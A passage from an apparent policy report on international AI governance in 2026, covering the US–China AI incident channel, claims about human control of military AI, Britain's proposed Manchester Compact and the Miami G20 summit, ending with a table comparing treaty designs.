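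The channel's rules are still vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, when the White House announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A cybersecurity bill now before the British parliament would give providers of essential services 24 hours to report a serious attack. A similar deadline for governments would make the channel far more useful. The channel also depends on each side answering when the other calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

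Regular meetings of specialists may help more than a hotline. Under a 1972 agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met almost every year to review collisions and dangerous manoeuvres at sea, even when relations between their governments were at their worst.

### A promise about military decisions that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026) reproduces the declaration that Trump and Xi issued with President Putin that day, and none of the declaration's four points concerns AI.

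The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. His statement is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it.

Bessent's wording leaves it unclear which military decisions must involve humans. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring to "any military decisions" in one statement and only "major military actions" in another. A drone swarm's attack on a single ship might fall under the first but not the second. It is also unclear what the human has to do. An officer who must approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, and could satisfy the rule by pressing a button. Kitsch Liao of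 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. The 2026 understanding covers many more weapons but is less firm, because a future government could deny that it ever existed.

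### What the governments say they want

The American position is that AI is mostly good and that the United States is winning. After the September summit, Trump put the American lead at a year or more and ruled out any slowdown, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". In Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but accepted that AI has bad elements and needs watching. He has also told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These statements are consistent if Trump accepts rules that the United States makes for itself but rejects rules that others make for it. His reasoning about the lead is less convincing, because in the race models a frontrunner with a large lead gives up little by being careful.

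Bessent also argues that staying ahead is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers are already using. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, disagrees with the administration and wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

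China supports human control of AI and joint work against misuse. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi as saying in September that AI development should be "always under human control". Xi said in the same sentence that the two countries had a responsibility to develop AI for good, which is not a call to slow down. Chatham House reports that Chinese AI investment was due to grow by 48 per cent in 2025, to $98 billion. Trump nevertheless believes that China wants to stop American progress. A slowdown by the United States alone would suit China, but a mutual one would leave China behind the United States, so its government may see little reason to ask for one.

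Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Chatham House observes that many developing countries prioritise access to computing power and data over regulation, and that richer countries without leading AI companies have also become less keen on strict rules because they fear being cut off. A country that has never trained a large model may see a limit on training as protection for everyone or as something that locks in its disadvantage, a criticism also made of the NPT.

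Both the UN and China have appealed to these countries. In February 2026 Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to help them build AI skills and infrastructure, about 0.6 per cent of what the largest cloud companies expected to invest that year. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, that would emphasize sharing the technology.

### The Manchester Compact

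Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, after the Miami summit in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit that Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
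- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public, especially in science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham announced the plan on 30 November and published a letter from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. They wrote that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They found "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute thinks that AI that improves itself without human help has come much closer in recent months.

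The first three guardrails describe a sensible system of checks, but they don't specify who the independent experts would be, what they could see or what would happen to a developer that failed. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This would help governments that have no testers of their own, but the institute would be a small resource for the whole world. Chatham House calculates that the £100 million Britain first committed to it, for two years, is less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

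The timetable is also a weakness. Burnham has said the world can't wait until November 2027 to act. If AI progress everywhere had sped up as much as METR measured at Anthropic, the year before the Manchester summit would bring almost as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate.

Companies have moved faster than governments but have not bound themselves. On 4 December King Charles III presented voluntary principles at Buckingham Palace to executives from six large technology companies. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Anthropic, which sent a representative, had said four days earlier that it would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety,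 but its rivals are not required to do the same.

### What to expect in Miami

The G20's leaders meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, with Trump as chair. In September a White House official said that the United States would ask members not to create any new institutions to govern AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Canada planned to argue for more attention to safety and public trust. Technology ministers then agreed on principles in North Carolina. According to *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (IANS, 2026), these aim to speed up innovation, investment and growth.

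NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) lists deregulation, energy and technological innovation as the main themes of the leaders' agenda. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that the United States has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Negotiators will hold their last talks on the joint declaration on 11 and 12 December, and they disagree mainly about trade.

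Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the summit. But Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move there and begin private talks instead, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. British officials speak of a "coalition of the willing", but the same report says the compact will need American and Chinese approval. Trump and Xi could discuss AI again in Miami, but according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), Trump has not confirmed who will represent China.

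### How the plans and promises measure up

The next table compares three of the designs, and what governments had done by early December 2026, with the seven features of agreements that work.

| Feature | Inspectorate | Intelsat-style project | Halting treaty | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared account of the danger** | Needs agreed tests of what is dangerous | Needed only among the owners | Needs agreement that nobody can yet control superintelligence | Partly exists, in the UN panel |
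| **Every dangerous party takes part** | Yes, if the United States and China accept inspectors | No, China would probably stay out at first | Yes, the two would lead it | Partly exists, in talks between the two |
| **Credible checking** | Its main purpose | Covers only the common project | Tracks chips and inspects data centres | Promised in the Manchester Compact |
| **Penalties cheap to the punisher** | Loss of chips and markets, if members certify countries | Loss of access to the project's AI | Cheap against small countries, very costly against large ones | Missing |
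| **A share in the gains** | Possible, as with the IAEA's technical help | Profits and access for owners | Existing AI only | Promised, with little money |
| **Rules that change quickly** | Possible, if a technical board sets the standards | Owners can vote | Essential, because training methods improve | Missing |
| **Protection against capture** | Strong, since it owns no AI | Depends on limits to the largest owner's votes | Weak, since two powers dominate | Untested |

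The two features that partly exist are fragile. The United States, the most important government here, opposed the UN panel, so the panel's account of the danger carries less weight there than elsewhere. The talks between Washington and Beijing include the right countries but are limited to exchanging information.

Outside checks on AI models are further off than the word "promised" suggests. Britain has proposed them, but China resists letting outsiders see its models, and Trump doesn't want to open up American work. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a start, because governments that test in the same way can at least compare results.

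Nobody has yet proposed a penalty that either Washington or Beijing would accept. American limits on chip exports come closest, since they show that a government can withhold something a rival badly wants. But they apply to China because it is a rival, however careful its developers are, so they give it no reason to be more careful. An agreement could turn them into an incentive by linking chip sales to inspections. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe, but it gives Europe much less influence over a system that an American or Chinese developer keeps for its own use.

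None of the global or US–China arrangements contains a binding limit on AI, so a process for changing rules quickly would have no such limits to change yet. The risk of capture is low while the new bodies have so little power, but it will grow if governments give them more. A veto is the more likely problem for now. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, and an incident channel between two countries ends when either stops using it.
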